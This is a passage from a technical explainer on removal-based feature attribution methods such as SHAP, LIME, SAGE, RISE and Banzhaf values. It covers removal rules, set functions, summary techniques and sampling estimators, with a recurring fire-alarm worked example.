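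$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - h(X_S))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - m(X_S))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(m(X_S) - h(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

The first part does not depend on $h$, and the second is zero only when $h$ equals $m$. In the fire alarm example, a surrogate given no features must predict one number for four equally likely outputs, 1, 1, 1 and 0. Their average, 3/4, gives the smallest squared error. If the surrogate is given only that the light is on, every output it has to match is 1, so it learns to predict 1. These predictions match the values from conditional removal. Covert and colleagues show that cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, has the same optimum.

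The argument requires $S$ to be drawn independently of $X$, which holds for REAL-X but not for L2X. The surrogate must also distinguish missing values from real ones. For census data, Covert and colleagues marked missing values with −1 because it never occurs in that data. They also gave the surrogate a list of which features were missing, which helped it match the original model.

How the random sets are drawn also affects the surrogate's training. If each of the 784 pixels in an image of a handwritten digit were hidden with probability one half, nearly every training example would show between 350 and 434 pixels, and the surrogate would be trained on almost no nearly empty or nearly complete images. Covert and colleagues therefore drew the number of kept features first, with every number equally likely, and then chose which features to keep.

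In practice, a surrogate only approximates this optimum. It is invariant to the hidden values because it never receives them, but its output may differ from the original model's even when no features are missing.

INVASE, a feature selection method, trains the predictor itself on partial inputs, so it does not need a second model of this kind. The objective has the same form, with the true answer $Y$ in place of $f(X)$. INVASE sets removed features to zero, as occlusion does, so the formula is again $F(x_S) = f(x_S, 0)$, but here the model has learned to treat a zero as a missing value.

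The last rule is to train a separate model $f_S$ for each subset of features and set $F(x_S) = f_S(x_S)$. The original 2009 version of IME used this rule, as did Shapley Net Effects for linear models and SPVIM, which extends it to other models. Feature ablation needs only the full model and one model for each feature left out, and the univariate predictors approach trains one model on each feature alone.

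Separate models trained on different subsets of features are technically a subset extension of the model trained on all features, but that model does not produce the predictions for smaller subsets. If every model were optimal, the results would still match conditional removal. In practice, a model trained without age may use the remaining features in ways the original never did, so I would not use separate models to audit a model that a hospital has already deployed.

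### What each rule costs

| Rule | Work for each subset | Data needed | Extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values, blurring, extended pixels | One model call | None, or feature averages | None |
| Uniform | Many model calls | Range of each feature | None |
| Product of marginals, joint marginal | Many model calls | Sample of cases | None |
| LIME's rule for tables | Many model calls | Distribution of each feature | None |
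| Tree paths | One pass through each tree | Case counts at each split | None |
| Generator | One or more samples and model calls | Training inputs | One generator |
| Surrogate | One surrogate call | Training inputs and the model's outputs | One surrogate |
| Missingness during training | One model call | Training inputs and true answers | The model itself |
| Separate models | One call to that subset's model | Training inputs and true answers | One model per subset |

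Exact conditional removal is missing from the table because the true conditional distribution is unknown for real data. Exact matches on the kept features are often too rare to average over, especially with many features or continuous values. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that instead gives more weight to similar cases. Few cases qualify if the standard of similarity is strict, and the method becomes marginal removal if the standard is so loose that every case counts as similar.

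Averaging over replacement values takes many more model calls than using a fixed baseline. Covert and colleagues drew 512 replacement values each time they evaluated a subset of features in their experiments on census data and handwritten digits. At that rate, evaluating every subset for a model with twenty features would take about 537 million model calls to explain one prediction, compared with about one million for a fixed baseline.

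Olsen and colleagues compared methods that sample replacement values with regression methods that learn to predict the model's output from the kept features. The regression methods often take longer to train but then produce explanations faster, so they suit someone who has to explain thousands of predictions from the same model. Sampling suits someone who has only a few to explain.

Fitting a separate model for every subset of features can be much faster than sampling. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) report times for explaining a random forest on a wine dataset with 11 features. Marginal sampling took about four hours for 250 predictions, while fitting a separate linear regression for every subset took under five seconds. The two methods estimated conditional removal about equally well. The average squared difference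 between the estimate for each subset and the model's full prediction, where lower is better, was 0.145 for sampling and 0.146 for linear regression. Fitting separate random forests reduced it to 0.071 but took more than nine hours.

Ignoring the links between features matters more when they are strong. On an abalone dataset whose features had an average correlation of 0.89, marginal sampling scored 8.68, while the best method scored 1.14 (lower is better). Marginal removal has a different target, so this gap doesn't mean its averages were wrong. But the two targets can be far enough apart that marginal sampling, though it takes less computation, is a poor substitute for someone who wants the conditional answer.

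### Removal operators from 2025 and 2026

Olsen and Christensen introduced a way to use separate models with much less computation. They used TabPFN, a neural network pre-trained on more than 100 million synthetic tables, which takes a dataset as part of its input and makes predictions without further training. For each subset, they used it to predict the original model's output from the kept features. This method is a learned substitute, a cross between separate models and a surrogate. Each subset gets its own predictor, as in the 2009 version of IME, but the target is $f(X)$ instead of the true answer. The method therefore estimates conditional removal for the original model without assuming that the model is optimal.

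On a version of the abalone data with eight features, this approach scored 3.3% better than the previous best method and cut the time from about 12 hours to 4 minutes. The time comparison favors TabPFN somewhat, since it ran on a graphics card and the older methods ran on ordinary processors. The number of subsets still doubles with every added feature. On a census dataset with 14 features, TabPFN took up to three days, compared with 35 days for a slightly more accurate tree-based method.

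TabPFN accepts missing values, so Olsen and Christensen also tried using it directly as a surrogate. They gave it the full dataset and marked the removed features as missing in the case to explain. On abalone data with seven features, one version of TabPFN scored 5.96 this way. When they also hid features in the example data, it scored 1.20, close to the 1.14 it reached with separate predictors. Evidently, even a surrogate that accepts missing values needs examples with the same kind of missingness as the case to explain. Olsen and Christensen suspect that TabPFN's pre-training included too few tables with entire columns missing.

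In a time series such as a heartbeat recording, setting part of the signal to zero produces a signal that no heart would make. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) divides a heartbeat into the regions that cardiologists recognize and describes each by features such as its height and width. To remove a feature, GRAIL draws a new value for it and generates a new stretch of signal to fit. It does this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth random curves, which takes the region's boundary into account.

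GRAIL spans two of the groups. It uses a generator to keep the signal realistic, but by default it draws the absent features from a marginal distribution, ignoring the features that remain. It can optionally condition on them instead. In its basic form, GRAIL also breaks the second condition for a subset extension, because it regenerates the signal from its description even when every feature is present, and the copy is imperfect. Menadjiev and colleagues report the resulting gap in the prediction, and can close it by adding, for each region, an extra feature that restores the lost detail.

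This generation is slow. A faster version trains a network to produce the final scores directly, with about a thousandth of the computation, but it is less faithful on synthetic signals with little structure.

Using a generator does not guarantee invariance to the hidden values. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) introduces TimeX_a++, whose generator receives the entire original series and a mask marking the parts to keep, so the hidden values can influence its output. Training discourages this by penalizing differences between the generated series and a reference in which background noise replaces the hidden parts. But the objective also rewards matching the model's original prediction, which could be easier if the generator uses the hidden values. This can be tested by changing only those values and checking whether the generated series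 changes.

A removal method that uses averaging can belong to a different group from the one its name suggests. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) compare ways of filling in missing parts of movement recordings, heart signals and audio. When a rule draws several replacements, they average the replacements and run the model once on the result, instead of averaging the model's outputs. With enough draws, their version of marginal removal becomes replacement by the mean, which is a fixed baseline. The order of averaging can change the result. If a model squares a feature that is equally often −1 and 1, its average output is 1, but its output for the average input is 0.

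They also found that generators vary widely in quality. On one synthetic dataset, they scored each method by its disagreement with the exact Shapley values for its own type of removal, where 0 means perfect correlation. A variational autoencoder scored 0.12, and a generator based on flow matching scored 0.41. Copying values from other sequences at random, which requires no training, scored 0.36. Even draws from the true conditional distribution scored 0.21, because five draws per subset left considerable noise.

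## The model behaviors that methods track

A removal rule gives a prediction for every subset of features, and the next choice is what to compute from those predictions. Covert and colleagues found six set functions in use. One is the prediction itself, and the other five measure error against either the true answer or the model's prediction with all features.

### Six set functions and how they relate

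| Behavior | Set function | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | $u_x(S) = F(x_S)$ | SHAP, LIME, IME, QII, occlusion, PredDiff, RISE and others |
| Prediction loss | $v_{xy}(S) = -\ell(F(x_S), y)$ | LossSHAP, CXPlain |
| Prediction loss averaged over possible labels | $v_x(S) = -\mathbb{E}_{p(Y \mid X = x)}[\ell(F(x_S), Y)]$ | INVASE |
| Dataset loss | $v(S) = -\mathbb{E}_{XY}[\ell(F(X_S), Y)]$ | SAGE, SPVIM, Shapley Net Effects, permutation tests, feature ablation, univariate predictors |
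| Prediction loss against the model's output | $w_x(S) = -\ell(F(x_S), F(x))$ | L2X, REAL-X |
| Dataset loss against the model's output | $w(S) = -\mathbb{E}_X[\ell(F(X_S), F(X))]$ | Shapley Effects |

Here $y$ is the label, or true answer, for the input $x$. INVASE averages over labels because two patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and it selects features that predict well across all the labels. The last two functions need no labels and show what the model relies on, whether or not its predictions are correct.

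All six start from the prediction. Putting it into a loss gives the two errors for a single input:

$$v_{xy}(S) = -\ell(u_x(S), y), \qquad w_x(S) = -\ell(u_x(S), u_x(D)).$$

Averaging those gives the other three:

$$v_x(S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(Y \mid X = x)}[v_{xY}(S)], \qquad v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{XY}[v_{XY}(S)], \qquad w(S) = \mathbb{E}_X[w_X(S)].$$

The Shapley value is additive, so the same averages hold for the scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee use this in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* to show that a feature's SAGE score is the average of its LossSHAP scores over the whole dataset. Explaining every case separately would be slow, so SAGE estimates the average directly.

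Shapley Effects looked different in its original form, which tracked the variance of the averaged prediction. With conditional removal and squared loss, the two forms differ only by a constant:

$$\operatorname{Var}\bigl(F(X_S)\bigr) = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X)\bigr) - \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - F(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

The first term on the right is the same for every $S$, so it cancels out of every marginal contribution.

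### The fire alarm, scored by its errors

When both detectors went off in a false alarm (label 0), squared loss with marginal removal gave each detector a Shapley value of −7/32 and the light a value of 0. Conditional removal split the same total equally among the three features, so each got −7/48.

If there really was a fire, the error falls from 1/16 to 0 and each feature scores 1/48. Measuring the loss against the model's own output also gives 1/48 each, with or without a fire, because the model's output is 1 either way. If one in ten such alarms is false, averaging over the possible labels gives

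$$0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{48} - 0.1 \times \tfrac{7}{48} = \tfrac{0.2}{48}.$$

CXPlain divides each score by the total to turn it into a share, which can mislead when scores are negative. For example, three scores of −7/48 would each become a share of +1/3, hiding the fact that the features did harm.

For the whole dataset, we can average over the four equally likely situations. The table gives each feature's Shapley value, in 48ths, for the loss measured against the model's output.

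| Situation | Hall detector | Kitchen detector | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors go off | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the hall detector goes off | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Only the kitchen detector goes off | −3 | 9 | −3 |
| Neither goes off | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| Average | 2 | 5 | 2 |

The kitchen detector scores −3 in the second row because its silence is evidence that the alarm is quiet, but the alarm is sounding. Over the whole dataset it scores 5/48, more than twice the hall detector's score, although the model treats the two detectors identically. The hall detector scores lower because it shares credit with the light.

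If the alarm is always right about fires, dataset loss against the labels gives the same scores as dataset loss against the output, (2, 5, 2)/48. If one in ten soundings is false, regardless of which detector caused it, and the alarm never misses a fire, the scores against the labels shrink to (1.6, 4, 1.6)/48. The scores against the output stay the same because the model has not changed.

### What the scores say about information

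Information theory measures how surprising an event is by the negative logarithm of its probability. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the result of a fair coin flip carries one bit. Cross-entropy loss is the surprise of the true label under the model's predicted probabilities, so a change in this loss can be read as an amount of information. Three quantities are needed:

- Pointwise mutual information is how much less surprising the actual label becomes once we know the kept features: $I(y; x_S) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x_S)}{p(y)}$.
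- Mutual information, $I(Y; X_S)$, is the average of this over all cases.
- Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average extra surprise from relying on one set of probabilities when outcomes actually follow another.

Covert and colleagues show that each set function then has a reading of this kind, up to a constant that doesn't affect the scores.

| Behavior | Reading under conditional removal | Also needs an optimal model? |
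|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Probability of the chosen class given the kept features | Yes |
| Prediction loss | Pointwise mutual information with the label | Yes |
| Loss averaged over labels | Minus the KL divergence between the label's probabilities given all features and given the kept ones | Yes |
| Dataset loss | Mutual information with the label | Yes |
| Prediction loss against output | Minus the KL divergence between the model's full output and its output from the kept features | No |
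| Dataset loss against output | Mutual information with the model's output | No |

An optimal model outputs the true probability of each label given the features. The last two rows don't need an optimal model because they concern a label drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities. For the fire alarm, the final row gives 0.19 bits to the hall detector, 0.44 to the kitchen detector and 0.19 to the light. These add up to 0.81 bits, the average surprise of learning whether the alarm is sounding.

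Without conditional removal, the score can't even be read as a measure of information. Marginal removal gives the light a score of zero, although seeing the light provides 0.31 bits of information about whether the alarm is sounding.

If the model is not optimal, the first four rows describe the model's performance rather than facts about the world. The fire alarm assigns probability 1 to a fire whenever it sounds, so a single false alarm has infinite cross-entropy loss, even though the detectors carry only a finite amount of information about fires. With an optimal model, SAGE scores are never negative. With an ordinary model, a feature can score below zero because the model uses it badly, which helps with debugging but reveals little about how the feature relates to the outcome.

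Interpreting these losses in terms of information requires stronger assumptions for regression. With squared error, the dataset losses measure how much variance the kept features explain, which can be converted into information only if the outcomes follow normal distributions. Even then, the result is of little use for the loss against the model's output on one input, because the full output is a single number with no spread, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Covert and colleagues consider it safer to read these quantities as squared distances and variances.

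### Probability or log-odds, and for which class

Most methods explain a classifier's "prediction", which can mean the probability $p$, the log-odds $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$ (which PredDiff uses), or the final yes-or-no decision.

An invented lending model has debts as its only feature. Low, average and high debts are equally common and give approval log-odds of 5, 2 and −1. We explain the prediction for an applicant with average debts.

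| Output explained | With debts known | With debts removed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.88 | 0.71 | +0.17 |
| Decision (approve above 0.5) | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 |

Knowing the debts leaves the expected log-odds unchanged, but it rules out the high debts that would have led to a rejection. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, prove a similar result for models with two independent, normally distributed features. When the average log-odds favor a yes and both features are at their means, both features score zero if the method tracks log-odds, but above zero if it tracks the probability or the decision. They also found cases where the sign of a feature's score, or which feature matters most, depends on which of the three outputs is tracked. Scores for the decision can jump when an applicant crosses the cutoff, even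 if the applicant's features barely change.

Log-odds have an advantage when a model is very confident. An increase in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 is only 0.04, but it raises the odds from 19:1 to 99:1. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) examines decision models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95, and uses KernelSHAP on log-odds because scores on the probability scale get squeezed together. But a patient or a loan applicant will probably find a change in probability easier to understand.

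"SHAP on log-odds" can still mean two different things, depending on whether we average before or after converting probabilities to log-odds. If the removed features could make the log-odds either 0 or 4, with equal chances, the average log-odds are 2. If we average the two probabilities first and then convert, the log-odds are only 1.05, as *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) calculates. Averaging the probabilities first recovers the evidence that each characteristic provides about default, if the model's probabilities are correct and removal is conditional.

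*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) requires all methods in a comparison to explain the same output. Otherwise, two methods may disagree only because they explain different outputs.

With more than two classes, the user must also pick a class, because the same feature can count towards one class and against another. Someone who wants to know why the model chose one class over another can explain the difference between the two classes' probabilities. *Shapley in Context* (2026) points out that this takes no extra work, since a feature's score for the difference is its score for one class minus its score for the other. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) removes the need to choose a class by giving each feature a set of probabilities, one for each class, as its score, though these are harder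 to read than single numbers.

### Explaining uncertainty

Explaining only a model's prediction can miss features that affect how uncertain that prediction is. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, $X$ and $Z$, where the outcome is normally distributed with mean $X$ and standard deviation $Z$. The best prediction is $X$, so $X$ gets all the credit, even though $Z$ determines how far off the prediction is likely to be. LossSHAP could help, but it needs labels, which may arrive too late. For example, an advertiser may have to wait a week to learn whether someone who saw an advert bought the product.

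Watson and colleagues instead track entropy, the average surprise of the outcome. With cross-entropy loss and correct probabilities, entropy and INVASE's behavior both average the same prediction loss over the possible labels. They differ in that INVASE weights each label by its probability given all the features, while entropy uses its probability given only the kept ones.

The result again depends on whether we average before or after computing the entropy. Suppose one feature determines whether a coin will land heads or tails, and both are equally likely. If we remove the feature by averaging the predictions over its values and then compute the entropy, we get one bit, so the feature gets credit for removing one bit of uncertainty. If we compute the entropy for each value of the feature and then average, we get zero because the outcome is certain in both cases, so the feature gets no credit.

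*A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026) uses the second order because it requires only the model's ordinary output. The resulting scores show whether a feature makes a given forecast more or less uncertain than the average forecast, which is narrower than measuring how much information the feature provides.

Koenen and colleagues study forecasts with several parts, such as the temperature at noon and at 1 p.m. They define three behaviors: the entropy of each part alone, the entropy of each part given the earlier ones, and the entropy of the whole forecast. To see why one is not enough, imagine two fair coin flips and a feature that, when on, makes the second flip copy the first. The feature is on half the time. Each flip alone has one bit of entropy whether the feature is on or off, so the feature's score under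 the first behavior is zero. The pair has one bit of entropy when the feature is on and two when it is off, an average of 1.5, so the feature's score under the third behavior is −0.5 when it is on. The score under the second behavior is also −0.5, all of it at the second flip. Koenen and colleagues prove that the scores from the second behavior always add up to the score from the third.

*EXPOSURE* (2026) explains uncertainty in agents trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error. It scores observational, inherent and belief uncertainty separately, but does not cover epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge.

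### Explaining generated text

A language model's answer is text, so a method first has to turn it into a number. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses the probability that the model would generate the same response after some of the context sentences are deleted. It converts this probability to log-odds and fits a linear model, whose weights become the scores. In one example, 32 random deletions were enough to explain an answer drawn from a context of 98 sentences. To explain a single statement, the method uses the probability of that statement given the part of the response before it.

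More recent methods use the logarithm of the response's probability, which is almost the same as its log-odds when the probability is tiny. Long responses usually have tiny probabilities. If each of 100 words had a probability of 0.9, the whole response would have a probability of about 0.00003. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give this log-probability as an example of what to measure when removing one piece of a prompt at a time. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also uses log-probabilities, and has the model score the original response word by word instead of writing a new one. This keeps the target fixed but requires access to the model's probabilities. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) notes that this requirement is a problem for ContextCite, since many leading models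 do not reveal their probabilities.

The response's probability is also a poor guide to which passages support an answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes a passage from software documentation that correctly answers a question. If the model learned the same fact in training, deleting the passage barely changes the response's probability, so the passage scores near zero. A user cannot tell from the score alone whether the passage is irrelevant or redundant. When Trinh and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B before and after further training, four methods' rankings of the passages had overlap scores of only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical rankings.

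They propose judging attributions by whether the model answers correctly, instead of by how probable its original words are. This change alone would not raise the redundant passage's score, because a model that knows the fact still answers correctly without the passage. Their test therefore uses a model that has not been trained on the relevant material. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already distinguished the sources that caused a response from the sources that support it. A near-zero score can be correct as a measure of cause, but someone checking whether a document backs up a claim needs to know about support.

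## The ways methods summarize each feature's effect

After the removal rule and the behavior determine the set function $u$, the last choice is how to summarize it. Covert and colleagues found eight ways of doing this across the 26 methods they studied. Five give every feature a score, and three select a subset of features.

| Summary | What it computes | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one | $u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$ | Occlusion, PredDiff, CXPlain, both kinds of permutation test, feature ablation |
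| Add one | $u(\{i\}) - u(\{\})$ | Univariate predictors |
| Shapley value | $\phi_i(u)$ | SHAP and its variants, SAGE, IME, QII, SPVIM, Shapley Effects, Shapley Net Effects |
| Mean when included | Average of $u(S)$ over subsets containing $i$ | RISE |
| Additive model | Coefficients of a weighted linear fit to $u$ | LIME |
| High-value subset | A small $S$ with high $u(S)$ | MIR, L2X, REAL-X, INVASE, FIDO-CA, Extremal Perturbations |
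| Low-value subset | A small $S$ whose removal makes $u$ low | Meaningful Perturbations |
| Partition | A split into a high-value and a low-value subset | Masking Model |

### Averaging a feature's marginal contributions

Removing one feature, adding one feature and the Shapley value all take a weighted average of feature $i$'s marginal contributions $u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)$, but they weight the subsets $S$ differently. Removing one feature puts all the weight on the set of all other features, and adding one puts it all on the empty set. The Shapley value gives every subset size the same total weight and divides it equally among the subsets of that size.

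The Banzhaf value, which grew out of a measure of voting power, gives every subset the same weight:

$$\psi_i(u) = \frac{1}{2^{d-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \bigl(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\bigr).$$

Medium-sized subsets dominate the Banzhaf value because they are the most numerous. In a model with 20 features, a feature can join subsets of 0 to 19 others. The Banzhaf value puts 64% of its weight on subsets of 8 to 11 features and 1/524,288 on the empty set. The Shapley value puts 20% of its weight on subsets of 8 to 11 features and 5% on the empty set.

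In the fire alarm example, under conditional removal, the prediction is 3/4 when no features are known and 1 once either detector or the light is known. Each feature can join four subsets of the other two, and it raises the prediction, by 1/4, only when it joins the empty one. Each feature's Banzhaf value is therefore $1/4 \times 1/4 = 1/16$.

The three Banzhaf scores add up to 3/16, although the prediction rose by 1/4. The whole rise happens when the first feature is added to the empty set. The Shapley value gives that step a weight of 1/3 for each feature, so the weights add up to 1. The Banzhaf value gives it a weight of 1/4 for each feature, so the scores account for only three quarters of the rise.

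More redundancy widens the gap. With eight lights instead of one, the ten scores would be 1/2048 each and add up to about 0.005, while the prediction would still rise by 0.25. The total can also be too high. If an alarm needed any two of three detectors, and removed features were set to zero, each detector would have a Banzhaf value of 1/2. The three values would add up to 3/2, while the prediction would rise by only 1.

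The original fire alarm's Banzhaf values are (1/2, 1/2, 0) under zeros removal and (1/8, 1/8, 0) under marginal removal. These match its Shapley values because only two features affect the prediction in those cases, and the Banzhaf and Shapley formulas agree for two features.

The Banzhaf value lacks efficiency but satisfies 2-efficiency, which means that if two features merge into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of their separate scores. Suppose we treat the hall detector and its light as a single feature, still under conditional removal. Its Banzhaf value is 1/8, the sum of the two separate values of 1/16. Its Shapley value is also 1/8, but the separate Shapley values add up to 1/6, so the pair gets more credit when counted as two features.

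This seems to favor the Banzhaf value when a dataset contains duplicates. But when the light becomes a separate feature, the kitchen detector's Banzhaf value drops from 1/8 to 1/16, whereas its Shapley value drops only to 1/12.

Covert and colleagues think the better property depends on the use. An auditor who has to account for an entire prediction needs efficiency. 2-efficiency is more useful when the division into features is arbitrary, as when a phrase is split into words. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep.

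### Why RISE gives credit to a feature the model ignores

RISE scores each pixel by the average prediction when that pixel is visible:

$$a_i = \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(S) \mid i \in S\bigr].$$

In its experiments, each part of the image stayed visible with probability one half. We can apply the same rule to the fire alarm, replacing removed features with zeros. Four equally likely subsets contain the light. The prediction is 0 for the light alone and 1 for the other three, so the light scores 3/4. Each detector scores 1.

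The light gets this score because RISE averages predictions only over the subsets that include it. The average prediction over the four subsets that leave out the light is also 3/4. The Banzhaf value is the difference between these two averages, so it is 0 for the light.

When every feature is kept with probability one half, independently of the others, the two summaries have a simple relationship. Writing $\bar{u}$ for the average of $u$ over all subsets,

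$$a_i = \bar{u} + \tfrac{1}{2}\psi_i(u).$$

Every feature's score contains the same $\bar{u}$, which is 3/4 for the fire alarm, so the features rank in the same order as under Banzhaf values. A heat map used only to compare pixels is therefore unaffected. But a feature with no effect gets a positive score instead of zero, and a feature that lowers the prediction can get one too.

Covert and colleagues compared summaries on census data. The clearest result was that mean-when-included scores were far from all the others. The shared $\bar{u}$ probably explains much of this gap, because they measured the distance between raw scores. Shapley and Banzhaf values were relatively close to each other.

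### One regression, four summaries

LIME approximates the set function with an additive model, which predicts $u(S)$ by starting from a constant $b_0$ and adding a coefficient $b_i$ for each feature in $S$. With unlimited samples, its scores would be the coefficients that minimize

$$\sum_{S \subseteq D} \pi(S)\Bigl(b_0 + \sum_{i \in S} b_i - u(S)\Bigr)^2 + \Omega(b_1, \dots, b_d).$$

The weighting kernel $\pi$ determines how much each subset counts. The penalty $\Omega$ is often the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which pushes small coefficients to exactly zero and keeps the explanation short.

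Covert and colleagues show that if we drop the penalty, four choices of kernel give four familiar summaries.

| Kernel $\pi(S)$ | Resulting scores |
|---|---|
| 1 for subsets of size $d-1$ or more, 0 otherwise | Remove one |
| 1 for subsets of size 1 or less, 0 otherwise | Add one |
| 1 for every subset | Banzhaf value |
| $\dfrac{d-1}{\binom{d}{\lvert S\rvert}\,\lvert S\rvert\,(d-\lvert S\rvert)}$ | Shapley value |

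Game theorists had already proved the last two cases, in 1992 and 1988.

The "add one" case has a short proof. With weight only on the empty set and the single features, the sum becomes

$$\bigl(b_0 - u(\{\})\bigr)^2 + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \bigl(b_0 + b_i - u(\{i\})\bigr)^2.$$

Setting $b_0 = u(\{\})$ makes the first square zero, and setting $b_i = u(\{i\}) - u(\{\})$ makes the others zero. A sum of squares can't be less than zero, and no other coefficients make every term zero, so these are the scores.

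The Shapley kernel divides by zero for the empty set and the full set. This amounts to infinite weight, so the fit must match $u$ exactly at both. The coefficients must then add up to $u(D) - u(\{\})$, which is the efficiency property.

With three features, the Shapley kernel gives all six remaining subsets a weight of 1/3, so it differs from the Banzhaf kernel only in requiring exact matches with no features known and with all features known. For the fire alarm under conditional removal, the Banzhaf regression has a constant of 7/8 and three coefficients of 1/16. It predicts 7/8 with nothing known, where the true value is 3/4, and 17/16 with everything known, where the true value is 1. The Shapley regression must match both true values, so its three equal coefficients are 1/12 each.

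Other kernels can break properties that all four summaries share. If every subset gets equal weight except the full set, which gets none, the light's coefficient under zeros is 1/8, even though the light never changes the prediction. This kernel makes the light's presence correlate with the detectors' absence, and the regression uses the light to correct errors in the detectors' coefficients. The penalty can also break additivity. Readers therefore need to know both the kernel and the penalty to tell which properties a set of "LIME coefficients" has.

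### Selecting features instead of scoring them

The selection methods look for a small subset that matters, and they state the problem in different ways. MIR asks for the smallest subset that keeps the prediction above a chosen threshold $t$:

$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{subject to } u(S) \ge t.$$

L2X and Extremal Perturbations fix the size at $k$ and look for the best subset of that size:

$$\max_S u(S) \quad \text{subject to } |S| = k.$$

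INVASE, REAL-X and FIDO-CA charge a price $\lambda$ for each selected feature:

$$\max_S \; u(S) - \lambda |S|.$$

Meaningful Perturbations looks for a small subset to delete, so that what remains has a low value:

$$\min_S \; u(D \setminus S) + \lambda |S|.$$

The Masking Model wants both at once, with $\gamma$ setting how much the deleted version counts:

$$\max_S \; u(S) - \gamma\, u(D \setminus S) - \lambda |S|.$$

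A concept from game theory connects all of these. If each player $i$ is offered a payment $z_i$, the excess of a coalition is what it earns minus what its members would receive:

$$e(S, z) = u(S) - \sum_{i \in S} z_i.$$

A coalition has high excess when its value $u(S)$ is much greater than the total allocated to its members, which gives them a reason to leave. If every feature receives the same allocation $\lambda$, the excess is $u(S) - \lambda|S|$, which INVASE, REAL-X and FIDO-CA maximize. MIR, L2X and Extremal Perturbations set the allocation to zero, so the excess is $u(S)$.

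Meaningful Perturbations minimizes $u(D \setminus S) + \lambda|S|$, which equals the excess of the remaining features plus a constant, $\lambda d$. It therefore finds a set of features to delete so that the rest are overpaid. The Masking Model maximizes the excess of $S$ minus $\gamma$ times the excess of the other features, with a payment of $\lambda / (1 + \gamma)$ per feature. Covert and colleagues conclude that the Masking Model's problem generalizes the others, though the match is looser for the versions with a fixed size or threshold.

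They also warn that selection methods may pick only one of several correlated features. The fire alarm example shows when this happens. The table uses $\lambda = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 1$.

| Problem | Zeros | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-value subset | Either detector | Either detector | Any one of the three |
| Low-value subset | Both detectors | Both detectors | All three |
| Partition | Both detectors | Both detectors | All three |

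A search for a high-value subset stops at one feature because one is enough to set off the alarm, and a second would add a penalty of 0.05 without raising the prediction. Which feature it selects is arbitrary. Under conditional removal, it could select the light alone, which the model ignores. A search for a low-value subset has to remove every feature that could keep the prediction high, so it finds the whole redundant group.

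The results reverse if the alarm needs both detectors. When removed features are set to zero, the high-value subset contains both detectors and the low-value subset contains only one, because removing either silences the alarm. The partition selects both detectors in both versions of the alarm. A user who wants a short list of features but worries about missing some would do better with the partition than with the more common high-value search.

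The result also depends on the settings. Under conditional removal, the high-value search selects no features if $\lambda$ is above 1/4, because no feature raises the prediction by more than that.

### What the methods actually compute

These methods differ in how much computation they need to calculate their summaries exactly. Removing or adding one feature at a time takes only $d + 1$ evaluations of $u$. The Shapley value, RISE's average and LIME's regression need all $2^d$ subsets unless the model's structure allows a shortcut. Finding the best subset of 10 features out of 20 means comparing 184,756 candidates. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case.

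**Sampling.** A Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added, so a method can estimate it by averaging over randomly drawn orders. IME, SAGE and Shapley Effects work this way, while RISE averages over random subsets. The estimates improve slowly as the number of draws grows.

KernelSHAP instead estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to a sample of feature subsets. It makes better use of each model call because every call helps estimate every feature's score. For years, nobody had proved how many subsets it needed for an accurate estimate.

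Musco and Witter (2024) proved an accuracy guarantee for Leverage SHAP, a modified version of KernelSHAP, in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*. KernelSHAP is more likely to sample very small and very large subsets. Leverage SHAP picks a size from 1 to $d - 1$, each equally likely, and then picks a random subset of that size. For a fixed accuracy, the number of evaluations it needs grows in proportion to $d \log d$ instead of $2^d$. In their tests, it had about half the error of the KernelSHAP code in the SHAP software.

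The guarantee is that the regression's total squared error will be within a chosen percentage of the lowest possible value. This also limits the error in the scores, but less tightly when an additive model fits the set function badly.

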